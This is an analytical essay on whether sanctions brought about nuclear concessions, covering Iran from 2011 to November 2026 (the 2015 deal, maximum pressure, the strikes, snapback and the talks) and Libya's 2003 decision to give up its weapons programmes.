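The United States got other countries to cut their trade with Iran by using secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with the sanctioned state. In December 2011 Congress threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. A country could protect its banks by steadily buying less Iranian oil.

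In March 2012, SWIFT, the Belgian network that banks use to send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks. In July, the European Union, which had been taking about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped buying Iranian oil.

Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, and much of the money from the remaining sales was held in foreign accounts that Iran could not freely use. The economy shrank by roughly 7 percent in the year to March 2013. The rial lost about half its value in 2012, and inflation reached about 40 percent the next year. The government caused some of this damage itself by replacing cheap fuel with cash payments it could not afford. Even so, the sanctions hurt Iran far more than the 1998 sanctions hurt India.

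Iran kept adding centrifuges at first, and had about 19,000 by late 2013. Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end Iran's isolation, became president in August 2013. In November Iran signed an interim deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. It agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, get rid of its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium and install no more centrifuges. In return it got sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including access to $4.2 billion of its own frozen money. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place while the talks continued.

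### What Iran gave up in 2015 and what it kept

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. The limits took effect in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps.

| | Before the talks succeeded | Under the 2015 deal | How long the limit was to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
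| Highest enrichment level | Almost 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 203 kg (300 kg when weighed as gas) | 15 years |
| Fordow plant | Enriching uranium | No enrichment; research only | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Nearly finished, and well suited to making plutonium | Original core filled with concrete; new design | No fixed end for the redesign |

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. It also accepted much closer inspection, including monitoring of its centrifuge workshops for 20 years. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, up from two or three months.

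Under the deal, Iran kept its main enrichment plant at Natanz, its scientists and a research programme on better centrifuges. It had to put its surplus centrifuges into storage but not destroy them. The deal did not cover Iran's missile programme, which a separate Security Council resolution addressed.

In return, the UN and the European Union ended their nuclear sanctions. The United States stopped applying its own but kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) explains. It promised to seek repeal of the underlying laws after eight years but left them in place in the meantime, so a later president could restore the sanctions without asking Congress. Iran's economy grew by more than 12 percent in the year to March 2017, mostly because it could sell oil again.

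### Why did Iran agree?

Those who credit the sanctions point to the timing. Iran rejected the Council's demands for six years while it could sell its oil freely, then accepted limits within a year and a half of losing more than half of those sales. Sanctions relief was also its main demand throughout the talks. This fits Miller's view that Iran had underestimated how severe sanctions could become.

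But the United States also changed its demand at almost the same time. The Council had been ordering Iran to suspend all enrichment. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, American officials signalled they could accept a small enrichment programme under strict inspection. Iran had wanted this since 2005, and the interim deal included it.

Iran's 2005 offer makes it hard to credit sanctions alone for the limits in the 2015 deal. Iran had proposed to start with 3,000 centrifuges, and the deal allowed it to run 5,060. The 2005 plan had weaker inspections and would have let Iran expand the plant later. Still, more than eight years of UN sanctions did not get the West a smaller plant than the one Iran had offered before they began.

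A third explanation is Rouhani's election in June 2013. Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, easily beat Saeed Jalili, who was running the talks at the time and had made little progress. Rouhani's team reached the interim deal within four months of taking office. But the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made the final decisions on nuclear policy, and he had allowed the talks in Oman before the election. Voters were also angry about an economy that sanctions had damaged, so sanctions contributed to Rouhani's victory.

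Military threats probably mattered too. In September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN that Iran must not stockpile enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for a bomb. Iran then turned part of its stockpile into reactor fuel and stayed below that amount.

Most plausibly, sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to want a deal, and American willingness to accept some enrichment made one possible. Rouhani's election mainly affected how soon the deal came. The years after 2018 are a rough test of this account. Rouhani stayed in office until 2021 and the sanctions were at least as painful, but the United States again demanded an end to enrichment, and no new deal was reached.

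### 2018 to 2025: maximum pressure

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

By 5 November 2018 the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted and put more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft on its sanctions lists. In 2019 it also sanctioned Iran's metal industries, the supreme leader's office and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that also runs much of the economy. European governments opposed the policy, but most large European companies left Iran to avoid secondary sanctions.

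The demands grew as well. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, listed twelve in May 2018, including a complete end to enrichment and withdrawal from Syria. Jentleson and Whytock would call this a problem of proportionality, because the United States was asking for much more than it had in 2015, and with less help from other countries.

At first the sanctions put effective economic pressure on Iran. *Iran's Exports Under Sanctions* (2026), a study from Stanford University's Iran 2040 Project, found that enforcement was effective from 2018 to 2020. Exports started to recover in 2021 and by 2024 had passed their highest level under the nuclear deal. That comparison is in dollars unadjusted for inflation, so it somewhat overstates the recovery, but Iran was clearly no longer cut off from export markets.

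The Stanford study gives several reasons. The Biden administration kept the sanctions but enforced them less strictly because it wanted to reopen talks with Iran and calm relations with China. Iran had also got better at evading them. Its tankers switched off their tracking devices and passed oil from ship to ship at sea, and small Chinese banks settled payments in yuan. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised oil prices and gave American sanctions officials another large target. Gardner (2026) reports the American treasury secretary's estimate that China had been buying more than 90 percent of Iran's oil.

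The Iranian government estimated that evading sanctions lost it 13 to 18 percent of its oil revenue compared with selling at world prices. Iran also had to barter some of its oil for Chinese goods and services, and many of the contracts went to companies linked to the IRGC. Private traders and the civilian government, who were among those best placed to press for a compromise, lost influence to the IRGC, which was making money from the sanctions. The IRGC had become what Jentleson and Whytock call a "circuit breaker" against outside pressure.

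### Did harsher pressure win more?

Supporters of maximum pressure expected Iran to accept a stricter deal than the one in 2015. The IAEA's stockpile figures show what happened instead. (They count only the uranium, without the other elements in the gas or powder that contains it.)

| Date | American policy | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Amount at up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Leaves the deal | 124 kg | 3.67% | None |
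| May 2019 | Tries to end all Iranian oil sales | 174 kg | 3.67% | None |
| February 2021 | New president keeps the sanctions | 2,968 kg | 20% | None |
| November 2022 | Weaker enforcement | 3,674 kg | 60% | 62 kg |
| November 2024 | Weaker enforcement | 6,604 kg | 60% | 182 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | Maximum pressure again | 9,875 kg | 60% | 441 kg |

Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, while European governments looked for ways to keep some trade going. From mid-2019, Iran broke the limits one at a time and said it would return to them in exchange for sanctions relief. Sanctions gave the United States leverage, but Iran could gain leverage of its own by expanding its nuclear program.

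Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew at almost the same average rate before and after enforcement of the sanctions weakened, by about 133 kg a month both from May 2019 to February 2021 and from then to June 2025. Iran had also gone back to enriching to 20 percent in January 2021, while Trump was still president and the sanctions were at their strictest. A defender of the policy could still reply that the worst increases came after enforcement weakened, since Iran did not reach 60 percent until April 2021.

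Weight is only a rough measure, because the later uranium was much more highly enriched. Sabotage and assassination also affected when Iran raised its enrichment level. Iran moved to 20 percent after its best-known nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was killed, and to 60 percent days after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for the killing and the explosion.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and restored the maximum pressure policy the next month. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent more than doubled between November 2024 and June 2025, although Iran had begun to speed up production in December, before he took office. The two governments held several rounds of talks that spring, but the talks stalled over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all.

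Comparing the periods does not settle what caused the 2015 deal, but it makes pain alone an unlikely explanation.

| Period | Economic pressure | American position on enrichment | Iranian president | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | Light, then growing | Must stop | Ahmadinejad | Programme grew |
| 2013–2015 | Heavy | A limited amount allowed | Rouhani | Cap |
| 2018–2020 | Heavy | Must stop | Rouhani | Iran broke the cap |
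| 2021–2024 | Heavy on paper, weaker in practice | A limited amount allowed | Mostly Raisi | Talks failed; enrichment to 60% |

Iran agreed to cap its nuclear program only when heavy pressure coincided with a demand it could accept. This pattern could be partly chance, because there are so few periods to compare. It could also partly reflect lost trust, since after 2018 Iran had reason to doubt any American promise of sanctions relief. Kondrashov argues in *Between Law and Politics* that the talks to revive the deal failed because American sanctions on Iran and Russia were so broad. That is probably only part of the reason. Iran had elected a hardline president, Ebrahim Raisi, in 2021, and its oil income was recovering, so it could wait.

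Harsher pressure got a fair test and did not win the better deal its supporters had predicted. In the seven years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran made no new agreement and its stock of enriched uranium grew about 80-fold.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told inspectors about a new enrichment plant, the country's fourth, at Isfahan. The inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

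The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working. Iranian officials have since said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot check this.

Two months later the European governments restored the UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 deal called snapback. Any party to the deal could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

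The right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. This restored six earlier resolutions that order Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water projects, as the three governments and the United States noted in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Russia and China refuse to recognise the restored sanctions. Snapback therefore kept a veto from blocking the sanctions but could not make Iran's main trading partners enforce them.

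The direct economic effect of the restored UN sanctions is hard to measure, because American sanctions already imposed most of the same restrictions. Iran faced severe economic strain and growing unrest in the following months, according to Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The government put down the protests violently. The Stanford study found that exports held up even in January and February 2026.

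Snapback did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran and the IAEA had met in Cairo on 9 September 2025 and agreed on a procedure for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned. Iran formally ended it on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Trump said the aims included keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but he also suggested the attacks might help bring down the government.

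The new strikes damaged the nuclear programme less than the 2025 strikes did. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran responded with missiles and drones and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil.

A ceasefire began on 7 April, and six days later the United States blockaded Iran's ports. It also let a waiver for Iranian oil sales lapse and added new sanctions. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) treats the three measures as one campaign of economic pressure.

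By June the two sides had narrowed the nuclear dispute to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of important sites and short-notice inspections, as Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported. On 17 June they signed a memorandum that left all of this for a final deal within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) describes the terms:

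- The United States would end the blockade and allow Iran to sell oil at once.
- Iran would let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz.
- Iran repeated its promise not to build or acquire nuclear weapons.
- The final deal would end all American sanctions and provide a $300 billion plan for reconstruction.

American officials said Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Within a week, the two sides disagreed about inspections. IAEA head Rafael Grossi indicated that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

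The memorandum collapsed over shipping before anyone could test its nuclear terms. Iran attacked commercial vessels that were using a route close to Oman, and the United States bombed Iranian targets on 26 June. On 7 July the United States withdrew Iran's permission to sell oil, ending about two weeks of sanctions relief, and a week later it restored the blockade.

Trump announced another sanctions campaign on 19 August and called it "ECONOMIC D-DAY". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to cut every economic lifeline of "a withering regime". The United States and Iran exchanged attacks again in early September.

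### The talks of November 2026

Several days of indirect talks through Qatar ended on 2 November without a breakthrough. Iran wanted the United States to lift the blockade, allow oil sales and cancel the newest sanctions before any nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*. The United States, which had tried giving relief first in June, now wanted nuclear concessions at the start.

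Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported on 6 November that Iranian officials were studying proposals about the nuclear programme. By 21 November the talks had stalled again, and mediators could not rule out a return to fighting.

The main dispute is over Iran's 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of this material could yield one bomb after further enrichment, so estimates of what the stock could produce range from ten to eleven bombs. Most of it is thought to be underground at Isfahan. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

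Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has said that Iran will negotiate about this uranium but will not send it abroad. Its security chief also refused, as reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran sent nearly all of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, but it has less reason to give up its current stockpile, which is one of its few strong sources of leverage left after the bombing. Diluting the uranium inside Iran could satisfy both sides on this point, since American officials accepted dilution as a minimum in June, but inspectors would have to watch it happen.

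Inspectors have no such access. In the three months before the IAEA Board's November meeting, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that they do not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replied that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

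Iran is still obliged to admit inspectors, and it may also be refusing in order to hide what remains. But its worry about targeting has some basis, because attacks have twice interrupted talks it was taking part in.

### Why the effects of sanctions and force can no longer be separated

Before June 2025, researchers could compare the sanctions with Iran's enrichment record, although sabotage made the effect of sanctions harder to isolate. The bombing that month made this comparison impossible. If Iran has stopped enriching, it stopped three months before the UN's order to do so came back into force, and Iranian officials attribute the halt to damaged equipment.

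Sanctions are only one source of the economic pressure on Iran. A buyer may turn down Iranian oil because of American sanctions, but a naval blockade could have stopped the tanker from delivering it anyway. Bombing, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the government's own failures have also damaged the economy. The United States lifted the blockade and the oil sanctions together in June and restored them within a week of each other in July, so the timing does not help separate their effects.

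Force has also made defiance more damaging to Iran, which has lost its supreme leader and most of its navy. But it has probably made a bomb more valuable to Iran too, because a government under repeated attack has more use for a weapon that might deter the next one. American talk of a collapse makes compliance look riskier to Iran's leaders, who may doubt that giving up the uranium would save them. Araghchi has asked what use an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". He wants protection from attack as well as relief from sanctions, so a concession now would be a response to both force and sanctions.

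The United States is also under pressure to settle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that US military operations had cost $38 billion by 1 August, and the price of oil rose from about $61 a barrel in January to $108 in September. This pressure on both sides makes it even harder to credit any future deal to sanctions.

No one can now measure the nuclear programme that the sanctions are meant to limit. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

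## Why did Libya give up its weapons programmes in 2003?

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors check that it had. American and British officials had been negotiating with it in secret for nine months. Libya mainly wanted relief from American sanctions, which kept its oil industry from getting the equipment it needed. The invasion of Iraq that March probably hurried the decision, but Libya had already offered to give up its weapons four years earlier.

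American officials disagreed from the start about why Libya gave up its programmes. President George W. Bush credited his willingness to use force, and Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya came forward five days after the capture of Saddam Hussein. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said the capture "didn't have anything to do" with Libya's decision.

### How far the nuclear programme had got

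Muammar Qaddafi seized power in 1969 and began looking for a bomb the next year. China, Pakistan and India each refused to sell him one, so Libya tried to build its own. It bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981, far more than it could use. In 1986 it received equipment for turning the concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich, but the parts came without instructions, and Libya took until 1998 to assemble them.

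A. Q. Khan's smuggling network supplied most of what Libya acquired next for its nuclear programme. In 1997 Libya ordered 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. Around the end of 2001 it paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a ready-made plant with 10,000 better centrifuges. It also received drawings of a Chinese warhead. These details come from *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of why threats so often fail.

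Very little of this worked by late 2003. Libya had one group of nine centrifuges in operation and had run two tests, both without uranium. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges but received mainly casings, according to the Acronym Institute. It had asked the network for 20 tonnes of uranium gas and got less than two. By May 2004 the IAEA had found no sign that anyone had tried to use the warhead drawings. Libya's first account of its purchases was incomplete, though. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reported in 2008 that Libya had sought centrifuges earlier than it first admitted.

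*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) says that Libya's nuclear programme had failed "over and over again" for three decades. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, and some of them agreed that the programme had never achieved much. But Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme, Matuq Matuq, told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she calls that estimate clearly unrealistic. American intelligence had been even less accurate, forecasting that Libya could build a warhead by 2007.

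The compliance test depends on how much the target's leaders value the weapon. If Qaddafi believed his son's estimate, he thought he was giving up a bomb that Libya was close to building. He actually gave up crates of parts, along with existing chemical weapons. Libya's plant at Rabta had made about 100 tonnes of blister and nerve agents in its first two years.

### Three periods of American policy

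Jentleson and Whytock explain Libya's decision by comparing three periods. For each, they judge whether American demands were in proportion to the means used to pursue them (proportionality), whether Libya knew what it would get in return for a concession (reciprocity), and whether it expected consequences if it refused (coercive credibility). They also ask whether the officials around Qaddafi blocked outside pressure, as "circuit breakers", or passed it on to him, as "transmission belts".

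| | 1981–1988 | 1989–1998 | 1999–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | American sanctions and air strikes | UN sanctions | American sanctions; threat of force |
| Proportionality | No: Washington wanted Qaddafi gone | Yes: demands over terrorism | Yes: repeated promises not to seek his removal |
| Reciprocity | No | No: Washington rebuffed Libyan approaches | Yes: agreed rewards for concessions |
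| Coercive credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya's elite | Mostly blocked the pressure | Divided | Mostly passed it on |
| Result | Terrorism and weapons work continued | Less terrorism, more nuclear work | Weapons programmes ended |

By this scoring, reciprocity was the only one of the three criteria that the United States began to meet after 1998. But Libya's elite had changed too, and three periods are too few to show which change mattered more. The table also does not show differences of degree, and an American attack was a much more serious prospect in 2003 than in 1993.

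### Force and American sanctions, 1981 to 1988

The United States stopped buying Libyan crude oil in 1982 and refined products in 1985. In January 1986 it froze Libyan assets and banned most other dealings. The damage was limited because Europe kept buying Libyan oil. Libya still pumped its full quota under OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and Italy's share of its oil exports rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987. Libya had also entered the decade rich. Its economy had grown by more than 10 percent a year in the late 1970s, and high oil prices in 1979–80 had brought a trade surplus of $15 billion.

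In April 1986 terrorists backed by Libya bombed a Berlin nightclub, killing three people. Ten days later American aircraft bombed Libya, including Qaddafi's family compound. American planners hoped the raid would set off a coup, but it strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals. His revolutionary committees, a network of loyalists, crushed dissent at home and supported violent groups abroad. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain blamed Libya.

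The raid also gave Qaddafi a new reason to want a bomb. He had first sought one for prestige and to match Israel. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if its missiles could reach New York. A senior official later told Braut-Hegghammer that the raid had strengthened the regime's commitment to the nuclear project. The later bombing of Iran probably had a similar effect.

### UN sanctions, 1989 to 1998

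In November 1991, American and British prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. Libya refused to hand them over, so in 1992 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. In November 1993, the Council also froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of some oil equipment.

Libya's exports fell by 11 percent in 1992 and 24 percent in 1993, according to Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005). Its economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993 and grew by less than 1 percent a year on average between 1992 and 1998. Unemployment reached 30 percent, and inflation reached 50 percent in 1994. Jentleson and Whytock blame falling oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement as well as sanctions. Sanctions were probably the smaller cause, because the Council never banned Libyan oil. Hurd points out that crude made up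 85 percent of Libya's exports in 1991 and that several large European countries depended on it.

Unrest followed. Qaddafi put down a coup attempt in 1993 by arresting about 2,000 people and executing six senior officers. Islamist attacks on the government left about 600 people dead between 1995 and 1998. In May 1998, Qaddafi sent 1,000 troops to retake Benghazi from Islamist groups.

All this pressure had some effect. Libya supported less terrorism, and it halted work at two chemical weapons plants after the United States threatened to attack them. But in July 1995, with its economy in very poor shape, Libya decided to speed up its nuclear work.

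Libya's leaders had reason to think that giving up the programme would gain them nothing. In early 1992 Libyan envoys approached two former American officials and seemed flexible about both Lockerbie and weapons, but Washington refused to talk until Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects. Libyan officials later told Braut-Hegghammer that they took this to mean disarming would bring no reward, and that they feared the United States wanted to overthrow the regime. Pauly thinks this fear was justified and dates Washington's move away from that aim to 1998. Jentleson and Whytock date it to early 1991, when Washington suspended its secret efforts to remove Qaddafi. If Jentleson and Whytock are right, the Libyans either did not notice the change or did not believe it, so the more moderate American demands could not yet have much effect.

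### The coalition weakens

By 1998 the United States and Britain were losing support for the UN sanctions. Hurd traces the decline through breaches of the flight ban. Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995, and a few planes flew between Tripoli and Egypt in 1996. Two Italian planes reportedly landed in Libya in April 1998, the first European breach. That June the Organization of African Unity voted to let its members ignore the ban from September. Five African governments promptly sent planes to Tripoli for the anniversary of Qaddafi's coup.

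These flights carried hardly any forbidden goods, but they embarrassed the Security Council by showing that governments no longer felt bound by its orders. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, said the Americans and British had trapped themselves in the role of "the stubborn negative ones". Madeleine Albright, then the American secretary of state, wrote in her memoirs that her government started to consider other options "as our prospects for maintaining sanctions dimmed".

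In August 1998 the two governments offered to try the suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Qaddafi had proposed much the same thing in newspaper advertisements in 1994, when an American official was "absolutely opposed" to moving the trial. Libya handed over the two men in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

Hurd attributes the breaches of the sanctions to Libya's diplomacy. Libya argued that the sanctions punished it before any court had heard the evidence, which gave friendly governments a respectable excuse to ignore them. A simpler explanation, "sanctions fatigue", is that coalitions always weaken as public anger fades. The coalition clearly did weaken, but it is hard to tell which explanation is right, because most of the early violators were African governments that already leaned towards Libya, and Libya had reportedly paid the Gambia's overdue UN fees.

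The timing is strong evidence against the idea that Libya gave in because economic pressure kept rising. UN sanctions had stopped more than four years before Libya gave up its weapons. Oil had risen from $12 a barrel in 1998 to $28 in 2003, and Libya's yearly oil revenue had roughly doubled, from less than $6 billion to an average of almost $12 billion in 2000–2003. If hardship alone had been enough, Libya should have disarmed in the mid-1990s. The states imposing sanctions also made concessions of their own over Lockerbie.

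### What the American sanctions still cost Libya

The American embargo remained, and higher oil prices could not make up for it. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, so it needed American parts. In 1999 the head of the national oil company said his staff were searching junkyards for parts to recondition. In 2003 Libya produced about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. It expected much better prices for new oil and gas concessions if American companies could bid. By then, the sanctions were mostly costing Libya future income.

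This gave some officials a strong reason to want a settlement. In the mid-1990s, "pragmatists" who wanted foreign investment quarrelled with hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. Qaddafi stayed out of the dispute until 1998, then sided with the pragmatists and declared that "the fashion now is the free market and investments". According to Braut-Hegghammer, the nuclear programme still had defenders among the regime's radicals, groups in the military and officials with a personal stake, some of whom had allegedly profited from the black-market purchases.

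### Relief in exchange for weapons

Secret talks between Libya, the United States and Britain began in May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first because the victims' families insisted on it and American intelligence saw no urgent threat from Libya's weapons.

Leverett (2004), who was on the State Department's policy planning staff in 2001, writes in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* that American and British officials gave Libya a "script" that year. It set out what Libya had to do and say about compensation and responsibility for Lockerbie. If Libya followed it, the two governments would let the UN sanctions end for good. The separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with other concerns, above all its weapons.

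Pauly considers this separation essential, because when one set of sanctions serves two demands, a target that meets only one of them may get nothing for it. Libya could now test, on the smaller issue, whether the states imposing sanctions would keep their word. It surrendered the suspects, and the Council suspended the UN sanctions. In August 2003 it agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion, and the Council formally ended the sanctions the next month. Libya had therefore seen compliance rewarded twice before it admitted to a nuclear programme.

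Washington also limited its demands to terrorism and weapons, although Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly wanted to add democracy and human rights. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favoured regime change, wanted a bigger part in the talks, but British officials persuaded the White House to leave him out.

The United States had linked its own sanctions to Libya's weapons since 1999, so the offer of relief does not by itself explain why Libya acted in 2003. The delay was partly because the Lockerbie case had to be settled first, which took until August 2003. The Americans also suspended the talks during the 2000 election because they feared leaks. A weapons deal in about 2003 was therefore plausible even without a war in Iraq.

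### Did the invasion of Iraq decide it?

The main dates support the rival explanations to different degrees.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Libya offers to end its weapons programmes | Fear over Iraq was not the original cause |
| Around the end of 2001 | Libya buys an enrichment plant and warhead drawings | Neither sanctions nor the offer of relief had yet settled the matter |
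| August 2002 | Qaddafi gives a British minister positive signals about weapons talks | Fits hope of relief, or fear of the coming war |
| Early 2003 | Saif al-Islam Qaddafi approaches British intelligence, before the invasion | Fits both |
| April to September 2003 | Four meetings, with no admission of a nuclear programme | The invasion was not enough |
| October 2003 | Seizure of centrifuge parts, then a first visit by weapons experts | Strong support for the seizure |
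| November to December 2003 | Libya hears more intelligence, then admits its nuclear aims | Strong support for exposure |
| Mid-December 2003 | Saddam Hussein's capture; Qaddafi hesitates | Fear made agreement harder |

Leverett argues that the Iraq war was not the driving force, because Libya made its approach before it began. This argument is weakened by the fact that the United States was openly preparing to invade by early 2003, so Qaddafi could fear the war before it started. Leverett was also arguing for similar offers to Iran and Syria, and his first-hand account covers the Lockerbie script but not the weapons talks of 2003.

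Stevens (2017) argues in *The Libyan Debate* that force mattered, because ordinary diplomacy cannot explain why Libya acted when it did, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq implicitly threatened Qaddafi's survival. He accepts that the Bush administration made no explicit threat and set no deadline. But Libya's foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, said that in 2001 Bush sent word through Algeria's president that Libya must get rid of its weapons or Bush would destroy them. If Shalgham's memory is right, the threat did not work quickly, since Libya bought its enrichment plant at about the same time.

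Fear also gave Qaddafi a reason not to confess. The United States had justified the invasion of Iraq by accusing it of hiding banned weapons, so an admission might have given the Americans a case against Libya. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told Shalgham. His son later said that Qaddafi had suspected a trap. After Saddam Hussein's capture, Qaddafi wanted to delay the announcement, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him. The Libyans had shown the inspectors their most secret work before the capture, so it cannot have caused the decision.

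Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor but probably not the most important one, and the dates support them. The threat of war made it more dangerous to keep the programme, but Qaddafi acted only once he thought he could safely admit to it. He also asked for a formal security guarantee and did not get one, an omission that looked much worse after a NATO-backed uprising overthrew him in 2011.

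### The centrifuge shipment

In early October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, stopped at the Italian port of Taranto on its way to Libya. They removed five containers of centrifuge parts labelled as used machinery. Weeks earlier, Qaddafi had angrily denied to the American and British negotiators that he had a centrifuge programme.

Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House kept it secret. On 7 October the negotiators told Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, what they had found. American and British experts were in Libya within two weeks. The Libyans told them more about missiles and chemical weapons but still claimed that their nuclear work was for electricity. On 20 November the CIA gave Kusa a recording of Matuq and Khan discussing the centrifuge deal. On the experts'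 second visit, in December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over the warhead drawings.

Jentleson and Whytock argue that the seizure made the threats against Libya more credible, because it showed Libya how much its opponents knew. Pauly stresses that it also could reassure Libya. If the United States already had the evidence, Libya gave away little by confessing, and a government looking for an excuse to attack would have published what it had. Saif al-Islam Qaddafi said afterwards that the discreet handling had reassured his father. He had an obvious interest in describing the surrender as an act of trust, and Pauly concedes that there is less direct evidence of how Libya's leaders saw such signals. The American negotiator, Stephen Kappes, reportedly told Kusa, "You are the drowning man and I am the lifeguard." He seems to have wanted both to pressure Libya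 and to reassure it.

The seizure is the best explanation for what Libya finally admitted, though it cannot explain why Libya was already negotiating. Before the seizure, Libya may have hoped to trade away its chemical weapons and missiles while keeping the centrifuges hidden.

Hurd's more cynical reading is that Libya no longer cared much about its weapons and traded them away once American interest had made them more valuable. Libya's secrecy counts against this, because a government that only wanted something to trade would not have paid Khan $100 million or more for a plant and then denied having it.

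### How much credit do sanctions deserve?

Sanctions were probably the main reason Libya wanted a settlement, and the offer to lift them gave it something to gain by disarming. They explain much less about the final months, when exposure and reassurance changed Libya's behaviour and the talks took place under the threat of war. The UN imposed its sanctions over terrorism and never made lifting them conditional on nuclear disarmament. The American sanctions also grew mostly out of terrorism, and only later became a bargaining tool over weapons.

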